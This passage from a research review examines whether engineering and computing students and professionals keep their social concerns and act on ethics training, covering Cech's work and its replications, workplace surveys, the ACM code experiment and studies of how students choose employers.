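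Howland and colleagues made the most direct attempt to repeat Cech's work. They surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in the autumn of 2015, the autumn of 2017 and the spring of 2019, and 226 students answered all three times. They built a social consciousness score from four items close to Cech's, which they picked from a longer list of social and political aims. They compared scores from only the first and last surveys, both of which 278 students had completed.

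Their students' average was 2.971 in the first year and 2.952 in the fourth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average for Cech's 326 students had fallen from 2.940 to 2.737. Dividing each change by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores spread around the average, makes the two comparable. The published standard errors and sample sizes imply a fall of about 0.26 standard deviations in Cech's study and 0.03 in the other. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A fall of 0.26 would move an average first-year student from the middle of her class to about the 40th percentile of first-year scores, so most students' later answers would still overlap with the earlier ones.

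Howland and colleagues found other signs of steady or growing concern. By the last survey, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that users are completely responsible for risky uses of technology. Agreement that an engineer's first duty is to the public did not change. The average score on eight questions about ethics knowledge and judgment rose from 5.57 to 5.91 over four years.

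In all three surveys, students also ranked health and safety first among seven considerations in engineering work, technical considerations second, ethical ones third, and social ones last. Howland and colleagues suspect that "social" was too vague for students to know what they were rating. The low ranking is also what one would expect from people who hold Cech's technical/social dualism. Cech's own seven items mention neither health nor safety, although both are in the first canon of the NSPE code, so her students could have become less interested in community work while caring as much as ever about health and safety.

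Their contrast with Cech goes too far in one place. They are encouraged by the high ranking of health and safety because, they say, Cech's students rated technical factors as more important than other considerations. But those students were rating what their programmes emphasised, and a student who thinks her department neglects safety may still care about it a great deal herself.

Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, found mixed results. They invited the 2,995 students who entered the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2017 to take a survey, and 124 completed it both then and in 2021. Scores hardly changed for awareness of social needs and for professional development, which includes students' views of the skills a professional needs. Scores for what they call professional connectedness, which concerns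 using one's professional skills to help people and society, fell significantly, from 5.65 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

| Study and measure | First score | Last score | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cech: social consciousness | 2.940 | 2.737 | −0.26 |
| Howland and colleagues: social consciousness | 2.971 | 2.952 | −0.03 |
| Schiff and colleagues: social awareness | 6.14 | 6.10 | −0.07 |
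| Schiff and colleagues: professional development | 6.39 | 6.40 | +0.02 |
| Schiff and colleagues: professional connectedness | 5.65 | 5.43 | −0.31 |

The fall in professional connectedness is about as large as the one Cech found. It suggests that students still think society has problems worth solving but no longer expect to solve them at work. Other results from Georgia Tech fit this reading. Students had come to give salary more weight relative to helping others when they thought about careers, and they tended to report less confidence that they could make a difference. In interviews with 19 students, Schiff and colleagues heard that teaching about social responsibility within the major was rare and unpersuasive, and that friends and the students' own exploration had influenced them more.

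If this happens, pay may explain some of it better than engineering culture does. Wilson and Bowen argue that many students choose engineering for its earning potential and set moral doubts aside for financial security, especially if they come from poorer families. Their paper is theoretical and includes no survey, but the Georgia Tech students' growing interest in salary fits their argument.

Only 59 per cent of the Georgia Tech students were engineers, so the pooled averages can't show whether engineers declined more than others. The scores for awareness and professional development also started above 6 out of 7, leaving little room to rise, so the survey would tend to miss improvement.

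### Why did Cech find a decline when Howland did not?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. Howland and colleagues' figures are consistent with a true fall of about a tenth of a point, but not with one of two-tenths like Cech's. The two studies also used different response scales. Howland and colleagues offered "not important", "somewhat important", "very important" and "essential", so a score of 3 meant "very important". On Cech's scale, a 3 meant "somewhat important" if there were four points and was the neutral midpoint if there were five. The similarity between the starting scores, 2.94 and 2.97, is therefore a coincidence, and Howland's students may have begun with considerably more concern than Cech's. The different labels are less likely to explain why only one group's answers changed, since each study used the same labels throughout.

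Events outside college are a better-supported explanation of the difference. In Cech's 2010 figures, the importance of helping to promote racial understanding fell by 0.39, 44 per cent of the total fall across the four personal items, but it rose among Howland and colleagues' students. Howland and colleagues point out that their surveys spanned the 2016 presidential election and a period of intense national argument about race. Keeping up with political affairs also became more important to their students. National politics could have kept their scores from falling, or Cech's students may have been in college when these issues drew unusually little attention. The other three items in Cech's study still fell by an average of 0.16 each, so the item on race cannot account for the whole difference.

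The later generation may also have arrived at college with different values, though one limited comparison suggests that their beliefs about careers were much the same as those of Cech's students. In *Exploring the Ethical Perceptions of First-Year Engineering Students*, Zhu, Gammon and colleagues (2022) put Cech's three career items to 86 first-year students some 18 years after her students had started. All three averages were within a tenth of a point of hers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few students, the study could have missed a difference of about 0.15, and it did not cover personal aims. Zhu and colleagues say their results confirm part of Cech's findings, but this covers only the high starting point. They plan to see whether a decline follows.

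The choice of colleges may matter too. More than half of Cech's later sample attended MIT, while 78 per cent of the students who answered all of Howland and colleagues' surveys attended the Colorado School of Mines or Purdue. If elite private colleges reduce students' concern more than public ones do, that could explain both results. But Cech found little variation among her own four colleges, which had very different histories and missions, so this explanation is less likely.

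Dropout from the surveys could also hide a decline in concern. Howland and colleagues lost 70 per cent of their original respondents, and Schiff and colleagues lost 85 per cent of their 845. Howland and colleagues' dropouts had started with similar scores to the students who stayed, but a student who loses interest in social responsibility over four years could easily ignore an e-mail inviting her to another survey about it. Her decline would then go unrecorded, however typical her first answers were. At Brigham Young, many students became ineligible for the later surveys because they left for 18 or 24 months of church missionary service. Only 33 of its 209 original respondents remained, and the missing students may well include some of the most service-minded.

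Howland and colleagues prefer a more hopeful explanation, that ethics teaching now counterbalances the technical focus of engineering degrees. They have no more evidence for it than Cech has for the opposite. Neither study had a comparison group, so a flat score could mean either that good teaching prevented a decline or that none would have occurred without it. The explanation from national events has more support, because one of the items moved in the direction it predicts.

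A study under way at California State University should help show whether Cech's findings depend on which students she sampled. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern*, planned to survey engineering students at five of the university's campuses every year from autumn 2025, using the same items as Cech. The students in Cech's study came from families with an average income of about $99,000. At California State, half of the undergraduates receive Pell grants, federal aid for students from low-income families, and about a fifth of all students are white. Wilson and Bowen cite research in which science and engineering students of colour placed more value than their white peers on working for social change, so these students might not follow the pattern Cech found. The study has no results yet, and students who started in 2025 will not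 reach their fourth year until 2028.

### Do the most socially motivated students leave?

The average concern of engineering graduates could also fall without any student's views changing, if the students who care most about helping people switch to other subjects. An earlier interview study gave Angela Bielefeldt, an engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reason to suspect this. Ten of the 34 first-year engineering students in the study had chosen the subject largely to help disadvantaged people. Seven of the ten left engineering within three years, compared with four of the other 24. Researchers interviewed nine of the students who left. Social responsibility played some part in the decision for seven of them, but it was not the only reason for any of them. They also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive teachers and a lack of choice.

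Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, tested the idea on a larger scale at one public university. She scored new students on nine statements, such as "It is important to me personally to have a career that involves helping people", and later looked up who was still in engineering. Among those who entered in 2011, 45 per cent of high scorers had left, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. The gap was ten percentage points for 2012 entrants and five for 2014 entrants. In the 2015 group, whom she followed for only three semesters, high scorers were slightly less likely to have left.

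None of these differences was statistically significant. Combined, the four groups lost about 37 per cent of their high scorers and 31 per cent of the others, a modest difference that could still be due to chance. The interview study suggests a much larger effect, but it included only ten people. They may also have been more committed than Bielefeldt's high scorers, who were roughly the top quarter of each year's entrants.

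Departures could lower a class's average concern even if no student's concern changed. Suppose that 100 of 400 first-year students score 4 on some measure of concern and the other 300 score 3, for an average of 3.25. If they leave at the rates of the 2011 entrants, those who remain average 3.20. At the rates in the interview study, they average 3.11. Departures would therefore need to be about as lopsided as in the interview study to produce a fall close to the one Cech reported.

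Students leaving engineering can't explain Cech's 2010 result, because she compared the first and later answers of students who had all stayed. Howland and colleagues also surveyed only students who were still enrolled in an engineering or technology major. If the students most committed to public welfare do leave, both studies miss part of what happens to the profession. Cech suspected that some of those who had resisted their programme's priorities would give up engineering after graduation, but her survey of graduates could not have found them because it covered only people who had taken engineering jobs.

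## Do practising engineers act when they see an ethical problem?

Surveys of students can show what future engineers value, but not what they do when a manager wants to skip a safety test. Researchers have asked working engineers whether they have faced ethical problems and what they did about them. Many say they acted, but nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, so it doesn't directly measure whether engineers act on their values.

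### Noticing and acting

In *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), Cech and Cynthia Finelli, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, analysed a survey of a representative sample of working engineers in the United States. More than 500 took part, according to an article Cech co-wrote for The Conversation. Over a quarter had faced a concerning ethical situation at work, and about a third had never been trained in public welfare, either as students or in their careers. Cech said in an interview for the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* that 17 per cent had faced a concern that made them think about leaving their job. If the 17 per cent and the "over a quarter" are both shares of the whole sample, around six in ten of those who faced a problem considered leaving.

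The share of engineers who say they have met an ethical problem depends heavily on what they are asked. Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, cite interviews in which 72.5 per cent of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma during their careers. They also cite a survey by Bielefeldt and Canney (2016), *Perspectives of Engineers on Ethical Dilemmas in the Workplace*, in which 18 per cent said they met such dilemmas frequently and 7 per cent gave one as the main reason they had left an earlier job. The survey found that the frequency of dilemmas varied with engineers' sector and discipline but not with their gender. Two engineers with the same values may therefore have very different records of speaking up because one meets more problems.

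In the 2024 survey, engineers who had learned about public welfare in engineering classes were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action, than those who had not. In The Conversation, Cech and her co-author don't say whether the 52 per cent compares all engineers or only those who had noticed an issue. This matters because an engineer has to notice a problem before acting on it. The table applies both readings to invented groups of 1,000 engineers.

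| | Untrained | Trained, if the 52% compares all engineers | Trained, if the 52% compares only those who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed an issue | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Took action | 100 | 152 | 198 |
| Share of those noticing who acted | 50% | 58% | 76% |

If the 52 per cent figure compares all engineers, those with training are only about 17 per cent more likely to act once they have noticed an issue (1.52 divided by 1.30), and they would act more often largely because they notice more. If it compares only engineers who noticed an issue, trained engineers are almost twice as likely to act overall (1.30 times 1.52). The first reading is more natural, because the article gives the two figures side by side as comparisons with engineers who had no training. The percentages might also refer to odds, which some regressions produce, rather than probabilities. In the example, 245 trained engineers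 would then notice an issue and 144 of them (59 per cent) would act, so the conclusion hardly changes.

A rise of 17 per cent could still understate the effect of training. Some of the 60 extra engineers who noticed something may have spotted subtle problems that others would have missed, and these are probably harder to raise with a manager than blatant ones. "Taken action" could also cover anything from a word with a colleague to a report to a regulator.

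### Did the training make the difference?

Cech and Finelli conclude that engineering classes can shape how engineers understand their responsibilities for years. But they relied on engineers' memories of their education, and students had not been randomly assigned to training.

Many engineers may have forgotten the ethics training they received. Accredited engineering programmes in the United States have to cover professional and ethical responsibilities, yet Cech told her university that only about a third of working engineers had received public welfare training in their undergraduate engineering programmes. Some of the rest may have attended unaccredited programmes or had ethics lessons that never mentioned the public. Others probably had the lessons and forgot them. *An Assessment of Engineering Students' Curricular and Co-Curricular Experiences* (Finelli, Holsapple and colleagues, 2012)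 surveyed 3,914 students at 18 institutions, who reported plenty of good-quality ethics teaching.

As in Cech's survey of students, selective memory could produce a link even if the teaching had no effect. An engineer who once reported a falsified test has more reason to remember a lecture about falsified tests than a classmate who never faced such a problem.

Students can also choose some of their training. In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (2025), Cech and Finelli describe an elective course they taught to 16 students, who they suspect were more committed to public welfare than average. They think a compulsory course might therefore change students' views even more. In a survey of working engineers, however, this self-selection would exaggerate the benefits of training, because people who already cared would be more likely both to take the course and to speak up later.

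Self-selection doesn't easily explain all of Cech and Finelli's findings. Training from a professional society is often voluntary too, so it should attract people who care about ethics, but they found that training outside engineering classes, including training at work, made comparatively little difference. In *Left on their Own*, Goldenkoff and Cech (2024) report that 46 per cent of the engineers had received ethics training from an employer, but did not become significantly more aware of their responsibilities to the public. Cech suggests that companies have little interest in teaching their engineers to question the company's work.

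Agha, Atadero and Hedayati Mehdiabadi (2026) surveyed 184 early-career engineers for *A Mixed Methods Exploration of Ethics and Equity in Early-Career Engineering Practice*. The engineers said that practical experience, training and mentoring at work had prepared them better for ethical problems than coursework had. This need not contradict Cech and Finelli, because watching a good manager handle a complaint may teach an engineer more than a formal ethics course run by the same company. The engineers may also be wrong about what influenced them. After bots interfered with the anonymous version of the survey, Agha and colleagues switched to one that identified respondents, which may have made the answers less frank.

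### A boss who falsifies data

In their 2022 study, Cech, Finelli and colleagues gave engineers a hypothetical problem, partly because people's memories of past dilemmas and of their training can influence each other. They recruited 120 engineers through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and paid each $18. The engineers imagined working on a phone camera for facial recognition and discovering that their boss was falsifying data to make the division look better, and that nobody else knew.

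Each engineer read one of four versions, chosen at random. The false data were about the toxicity of the camera's materials, whether the scanner worked equally well on light and dark skin, whether the camera met the requirements of US disability law, or the number of sexual harassment reports in the division. The engineers then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns of the table show how much lower the ratings were among engineers who remembered undergraduate training in each subject, after adjusting for differences such as gender and years since graduation.

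| Statement | Average rating | Ethical responsibilities | Public welfare | Societal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | 2.89 | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time in organisations | 3.34 | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | 3.54 | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| My colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | 3.22 | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

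Asterisks mark statistically significant differences at the usual 5 per cent level. Engineers with training were much less likely to dismiss the problem as irrelevant. None of the six differences in how they felt about reporting it was significant, although the researchers' summary lists greater comfort with reporting as a finding. Only about 23 of the 120 had been taught about public welfare, so the study could have missed a real effect. The results fit the more modest reading of the 2024 figures, in which training mainly helps engineers to recognise a problem as theirs. But none of the four statements covers whether the engineer would actually report the boss.

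The differences between the four versions are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Engineers who read about harassment reports agreed more strongly than those who read about toxic materials that the issue was irrelevant to their work (by 0.84 points) and that reporting it was outside their comfort zone (by 0.97). Those who read about disability law data were also less comfortable reporting the issue. Responses to the skin-tone version did not differ significantly from responses to the toxicity version on any statement, but only about 30 people read each version, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

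Engineers may be right to expect that they will lose some respect if they report a problem. In a pilot survey that Cech and Finelli describe in *Training Watchdog Engineers*, half of the engineers agreed that "raising concerns about diversity undermines one's credibility as an engineer". An engineer who holds back from reporting a biased scanner may care about the bias but expect, fairly accurately, that colleagues would think less of them for reporting it.

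### Do new engineers know whom to tell?

Some people notice a problem and want to act but don't know how. Goldenkoff and Cech interviewed 62 second-year master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university in the American Midwest, 37 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. Nearly all had done internships, and a little under half had held full-time jobs before returning to university.

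Most of the students worried about AI. They mentioned biased training data, loss of privacy, energy use, military applications and the spread of false information. But more than half felt ill-equipped to deal with an ethical problem at work, and many had never considered that they might face one. About half had some idea of how to report a concern within their university or company, but most were unsure what they would do if the organisation dismissed it. One student said he would go to his managers, whom he trusted, but probably wouldn't know what to do if they weren't receptive.

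A few saw no need to know. One had learned as an undergraduate that ethics was the legal team's job, and another said he didn't care about contacting anyone outside his company. But two-thirds of the students wanted more training in AI ethics.

Only about 12 per cent of the students invited took part. Goldenkoff and Cech had advertised the interviews as about engineering education and the profession, without singling out ethics, so the volunteers may not have been unusually conscientious. A larger limitation is that most of the students were predicting how they would react to a situation they had never faced. A student who feels unprepared may still ask a colleague for advice and act well, and a confident student may say nothing.

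### What early-career engineers met and did

*Early-Career Engineers' Views on the Ethical Climate of Professional Engineering Workplaces* (Alipio Corena and Claussen, 2026) analyses interviews from 2022 and 2023 with 29 engineers in their first years of work. About two-thirds had taken part as students in the research project that produced Howland and colleagues' surveys. Many of the problems the engineers described began with pressure to save time or money.

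An engineer with the pseudonym Santiago was behind schedule on a light fixture because it did not meet safety standards. His supervisor told him to "jerry rig" something to get it out, but Santiago refused because the fixture might fail and injure someone. The supervisor asked why the company had engineers at all. Sabrina, who worked on engines, opposed a plan by her bosses and a senior engineer to stop reviewing every engine in order to save money. She did not want her name on a design that might "blow up later on". Chad, who worked for an aerospace company, sometimes had moral objections to its weapons work. He asked for other assignments when he could, but felt that refusing outright would mean leaving.

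All three noticed a problem and acted on it, but they had different amounts of power. Santiago could withhold his work on the fixture, while Chad could at most avoid taking part, since the company could give the job to someone else.

Bart's case shows how an engineer can act conscientiously without protecting anyone. He tested waste at a plant that burned chemicals, and found very high levels of chlorine in a sample from a tanker. Alipio Corena and Claussen cite his response as an example of strong compliance with the law, because he and a co-worker flagged the discrepancy and checked it against the plant's permit. Jesiek, Stepback and colleagues report in *Encounters With Engineering Ethics* that Bart's team then modelled the emissions using worst-case assumptions and concluded that the plant had stayed within its limits, but by then most of the problematic waste had been burned. If the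 model had shown a breach, the team could only have reported it and tried to prevent another.

Speaking up can also take a long time. Sadie, a new project manager at a gas products company, had a mentor who constantly criticised her without offering useful advice. She feared losing her job and thought this might be normal in an industrial plant. She asked more experienced colleagues for advice and complained only after several months. Her manager repeatedly avoided the subject, but eventually she no longer had to deal with the mentor. If a researcher had asked her halfway through whether she had acted, she would have said no.

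Stepback, Zoltowski and colleagues, in *Identifying Critical Incidents Related to Ethics Among Early-Career Engineers*, sorted the experiences of 20 of the project's participants into categories and counted 20 ethical actions and six ethical failures. These counts don't measure how often young engineers do the right thing. The researchers included only incidents that had changed how the interviewee thought or behaved, and one incident could fall into several categories. Interviewees also choose which stories to tell, and few volunteer one about noticing a fault and keeping quiet. Not every ethical action concerned engineering. In one, a man called Brody had to decide whether to take the plant ambulance without permission to help an injured co-worker.

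Survey answers can show that an engineer faced pressure without showing how the engineer responded. In *Integrating Real-World Ethical Dilemmas into Engineering Education* (2026), Agha and colleagues quote an engineer who was pressured to finish a 30-day project in less than two weeks. They turned the answer into a teaching case about a chemical engineer who must decide whether to comply. The suggested solutions include documenting the risks in writing, but it is unclear from the quoted answer whether the real engineer did anything similar.

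### Cheating at college and misconduct at work

People may be more candid about small offences than about moments when public safety was at stake. *Does Academic Dishonesty Relate to Unethical Behavior in Professional Practice?* (Harding, Carpenter and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 130 engineering students at two private universities where students often work in industry. Those surveyed had worked full-time for an average of nearly seven months in the previous year. They recalled one occasion when they were tempted to cheat at college and one when they were tempted to break a workplace policy, and reported what they did. To encourage honesty, the researcher left the room and the students put their anonymous answers in an envelope.

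Of the 130 students, 36 per cent said they had cheated in college and 30 per cent said they had broken a workplace policy. Harding, Finelli and Carpenter (2006), in *Cheating in College and its Influence on Ethical Behavior*, give slightly higher figures from the same survey and conclude that students made the same decisions whether they were at college or at work. But 44 per cent of the students did not answer the question about work, and 14 per cent did not answer the one about college. Among those who answered each question, 42 per cent said they had cheated and 53 per cent said they had broken a workplace policy. Some of those who left the work question blank had no job or no temptation to report, and others may have preferred not to admit what they did.

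Most of the workplace offences had little to do with public welfare. Almost half of the students had felt tempted to misuse company supplies, nearly a third to falsify records (usually time cards), and about 15 per cent to ignore a safety problem. Some explained the temptation by saying that the act seemed harmless or that the company deserved it. Bandura calls this kind of excuse moral disengagement.

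The link Harding and colleagues found is between misconduct at work and cheating in high school, despite the later paper's title. Of the students who had cheated frequently in high school, 63.6 per cent had broken the workplace policy, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who had never cheated. The groups were tiny, and the higher figure appears to represent seven of 11 people. Across the sample, the correlation was .242, so high-school cheating accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in what students did at work. Even this modest link could arise because students who are willing to admit frequent cheating are also more willing to admit breaking rules at work.

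In the two-year survey that Howland and colleagues describe, students' moral reasoning improved but cheating also increased, so better reasoning does not seem to protect reliably against cheating. Improving a class's reasoning is therefore not enough to reduce its cheating. But these are averages, and some students may have reasoned better while others began to cheat more, so they don't show that the students whose reasoning improved were the ones who cheated.

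## Do computing students and software developers apply the ethics they are taught?

Surveys of working engineers depend on what the engineers remember of their training. Some computing researchers have avoided this weakness by giving people a code of ethics or an ethics lesson and measuring what changed. But most measured knowledge, attitudes or choices in hypothetical cases, and very few have tracked participants' real decisions.

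### Does seeing the ACM code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another browser tab. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 vignettes about work, choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

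The researchers had first tried asking people about their own ethical decisions, but concluded that developers might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. They based seven of the 11 vignettes on questions that developers had posted to an online forum, about topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students. Two vignettes resemble famous cases. In one, the developer can take data home on a personal drive, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code before leaving for Uber. In the other, the developer can build software that evades a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

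Seeing the ACM code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. The table shows the two famous cases.

| Would do it | Students, code | Students, no code | Professionals, code | Professionals, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take data home on a personal drive | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

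The published counts for the first row label the answers only as A and B. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have built the software, and the counts fit this only if A means building it.

Forty per cent of the professionals said they would build software to evade a test, yet 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour is definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. This compares a hypothetical choice with an attitude, and a developer can think ethics helps a career without valuing it for its own sake.

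### What can a null result show?

Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that the team was "unable to find any effect" of the code, which is more accurate than saying that the code has no effect. With so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. If half of the people who had not seen the code chose a particular action, the code would have to raise that share to about 76 per cent among professionals, or 83 per cent among students, to give a four-in-five chance of a significant result on one vignette.

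The real threshold was even stricter, because McNamara and colleagues corrected for the number of vignettes. Without a correction, eleven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level have a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm even if the code has no effect. In one vignette about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not. That difference was significant only before the correction, so it could be a real effect or a false alarm.

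If students and professionals are combined, 33 per cent of those who saw the code would build the test-evading software, compared with 31 per cent of those who didn't see it. These figures are consistent with anything from the code reducing the share by 12 percentage points to increasing it by 16. A 12-point reduction would be well worth the small effort of showing people a page of text, and the experiment can't rule it out. But the results are strong evidence against the hope that seeing the code would stop nearly everyone.

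Participants in the comparison group had also read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal, not whether such appeals work. Participants also did not need to study the code closely. When the researchers checked whether students had read it, they counted anyone who had opened the full text or spent 30 seconds on the company description.

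The choice of vignettes may also have hidden an effect of the code. McNamara and colleagues preferred cases that people in a pilot had disagreed on, reasoning that nobody needs a code to answer an easy question. But the code's principles often conflict in hard cases, so consulting it might move two people's answers in opposite directions. A code may also help in ways that a questionnaire can't measure. For example, a developer can cite it when she refuses her manager's request to fake a test result, but the participants faced no such pressure.

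Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest study is an earlier one, *Ethics in the IT Profession* (2016), in which IT professionals in Wellington, New Zealand, discussed three short cases. Half had a copy of their national institute's code, and the two groups gave similar answers. The sample was small, so this adds only a little support. Research on other occupations is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect, including the business-student study on which they modelled their own.

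In McNamara and colleagues' most hopeful finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have built the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. The researchers suggest that linking decisions to infamous news stories might influence developers. That is possible, but the students weren't randomly assigned to learn about the scandal. Those who followed the story may have already cared more about ethics, or may have simply known which answer would look bad.

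### Do ethics modules do more?

An ethics module, usually one or more class sessions within a technical course, gives students longer to think than a questionnaire does. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes a pilot programme of such modules at Harvard. In every course, more than 80 per cent of students agreed that the sessions were interesting, but this is little evidence of what they would do with the lessons.

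Researchers at the University of Toronto measured attitudes closer to readiness to act. After two modules in an early programming course, students were significantly more interested in ethics and more confident about identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues, according to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which students' scores dropped between semesters, although a module in the next semester could restore them. Several modules in one semester raised confidence no more than one did. The Toronto team concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain these attitudes. If scores fall within months, however, they may also fall after graduation, when the modules stop.

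In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied whether students on work placements were better at recognising ethical issues at work if they had taken modules, and whether they thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues. Horton later told the University of Toronto that the team had evidence of both. The paper is more cautious, concluding that modules "can" have these effects and that more research is needed. It comes closer to measuring conduct than the other evaluations of modules do, but whether a module helped is still self-reported, and students who enjoyed the module may be more willing to credit it.

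Evidence from newer AI courses is mostly about students' knowledge and confidence. In *The World of AI* (2025), first-year engineering students' average score for "responsibility and safeguards" rose from 5.9 to 8.5. The score was based on two multiple-choice questions, and the correct answer to one was "expand data collection in underrepresented communities". Ines, the developer of the recruitment model, could answer both correctly and still ship her model untested. In *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025), more than 90 per cent of the students who responded agreed with most of the positive statements about their course. One statement was that they felt better prepared to join public conversations about AI.

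Teachers often hope for more than this. In Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI*, the computer scientist Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi says she wants students from her AI ethics course to challenge problematic practices at work, even when that is difficult. Her students also learn that standards of fairness can conflict. A student who understands this conflict may finish the course less sure of what to do than when she started, so on a confidence scale she would appear to have learned nothing or gone backwards.

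### Do students think ethics is part of the job?

Students can accept what an ethics class teaches without thinking of it as part of computer science. On the first day of an advanced programming class described in Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Uncovering Ethical Concerns in Programming*, 85 per cent of students agreed that computer scientists have a duty to consider the social impact of their work, but 48 per cent agreed that they have done their job if their program works and is maintainable. If every student answered both questions, at least 33 per cent agreed with both statements. They may not have noticed any conflict, or they may see the duty as theirs as citizens but not as part of their paid work. Ines could sincerely hold that view and still leave the bias test to someone else.

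These answers are about attitudes, as is most of what researchers know about students' professional identity. Abdalla and colleagues cite interviews by Hana Darling-Wolf and Elizabeth Patitsas with only eight computer science undergraduates, all from McGill University in Montreal. The students differed over how much ethics mattered to them personally, but agreed that their courses, activities outside class and likely employers did not reward ethical behaviour. A student who cares about ethics may therefore conclude that technical skill is what makes someone a good computer scientist. Abdalla and colleagues also cite interviews at the University of Colorado Boulder, which suggest that it is hard to interest students in ethics because they think employers don't value it.

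This resembles Cech's technical/social dualism, but it puts more weight on rewards. Employers could change students' behaviour by asking about ethics in job interviews if students neglect it because they expect no credit for it. But students who have come to think that ethics is not really computing might just prepare an answer.

Students who do think about ethics may not use the theories they have learned. In another study that Abdalla and colleagues describe, students in a computing ethics course decided what to do in hypothetical cases, such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software to meet a deadline. Few referred to the ethical theories from the course. They may still have chosen well, since a person can see why faulty software is a problem without naming a theory.

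### How do students choose employers?

Researchers can compare students' stated concerns with their behaviour by looking at where they apply for jobs. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, most of them in their final year or just out of university. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job and listed the companies they had applied to. They then rated their concern about five uses of their labour, including military work and invasions of privacy. If someone had applied to a company whose record conflicted with a stated concern, the researchers gave examples of that record and asked for an explanation.

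Respondents ranked pay highest, at an average position of 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns last of the six listed considerations, at 5.01. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company despite a relevant concern, only 55 per cent said the examples made them less likely to apply there.

The survey therefore measures attitudes and real, though self-reported, conduct. But applying for a job is a small commitment, since a student can apply to 50 companies in a month and turn down any of them later. One respondent said that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would be "a factor in accepting a role". The low ranking of ethics is also ambiguous, because a student who cares mainly about pay may still refuse to work for an arms manufacturer.

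Some respondents also did not know of any conflict. Depending on the issue, between 50 and 83 per cent of those concerned had some awareness of the examples. The rest applied without knowing about them, so their applications are weak evidence that they were willing to set their values aside.

Among those who would still apply, about a fifth said that the salary and prestige outweighed their concern. About as many wanted to do more research or said it would depend on their role, and a similar share argued that all large companies do such things or made another moral argument. Students worried about military work often said that their own project mattered more than the company's contracts, while those worried about mental health tended to hold users or lawmakers responsible. Canadians more often described a desperate need for any job, and Americans more often mentioned the rewards.

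Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students rely heavily on moral disengagement, Bandura's term for excusing conduct that breaks one's own standards. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They classified 18 per cent of respondents as morally disengaged, based on students' explanations of how concerned they were about each issue. One of their examples is a student who saw little harm in companies collecting data because he or she had nothing to hide. That may be a poor argument, but a student who sincerely believes it is not breaking his or her own standards. The label fits better when someone calls a company's practice wrong but applies to work there anyway, reasoning that another applicant would otherwise take the job.

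Students also thought their field cared less than they did. Thirty per cent were concerned or strongly concerned about military uses of their labour, but respondents put the figure for the field at 17 per cent. On privacy, 22 per cent were strongly concerned, but only 1 per cent thought this was typical of the field. Abdalla and colleagues infer that students underestimate their peers' concern. If so, some may keep quiet because they wrongly believe they are alone. But, as the researchers acknowledge, people who volunteer for unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged. Respondents may also have exaggerated their own concern. Their estimates of the field could therefore be more accurate than the survey suggests.

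The survey can't show whether ethics teaching failed these students, because nearly all of them had received some, leaving no untaught group for comparison. Course syllabuses do suggest one reason why students might not apply the teaching when looking for jobs. Abdalla and colleagues examined ethics syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as people who would have moral responsibilities at work.

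### Can a chatbot help developers who are already working?

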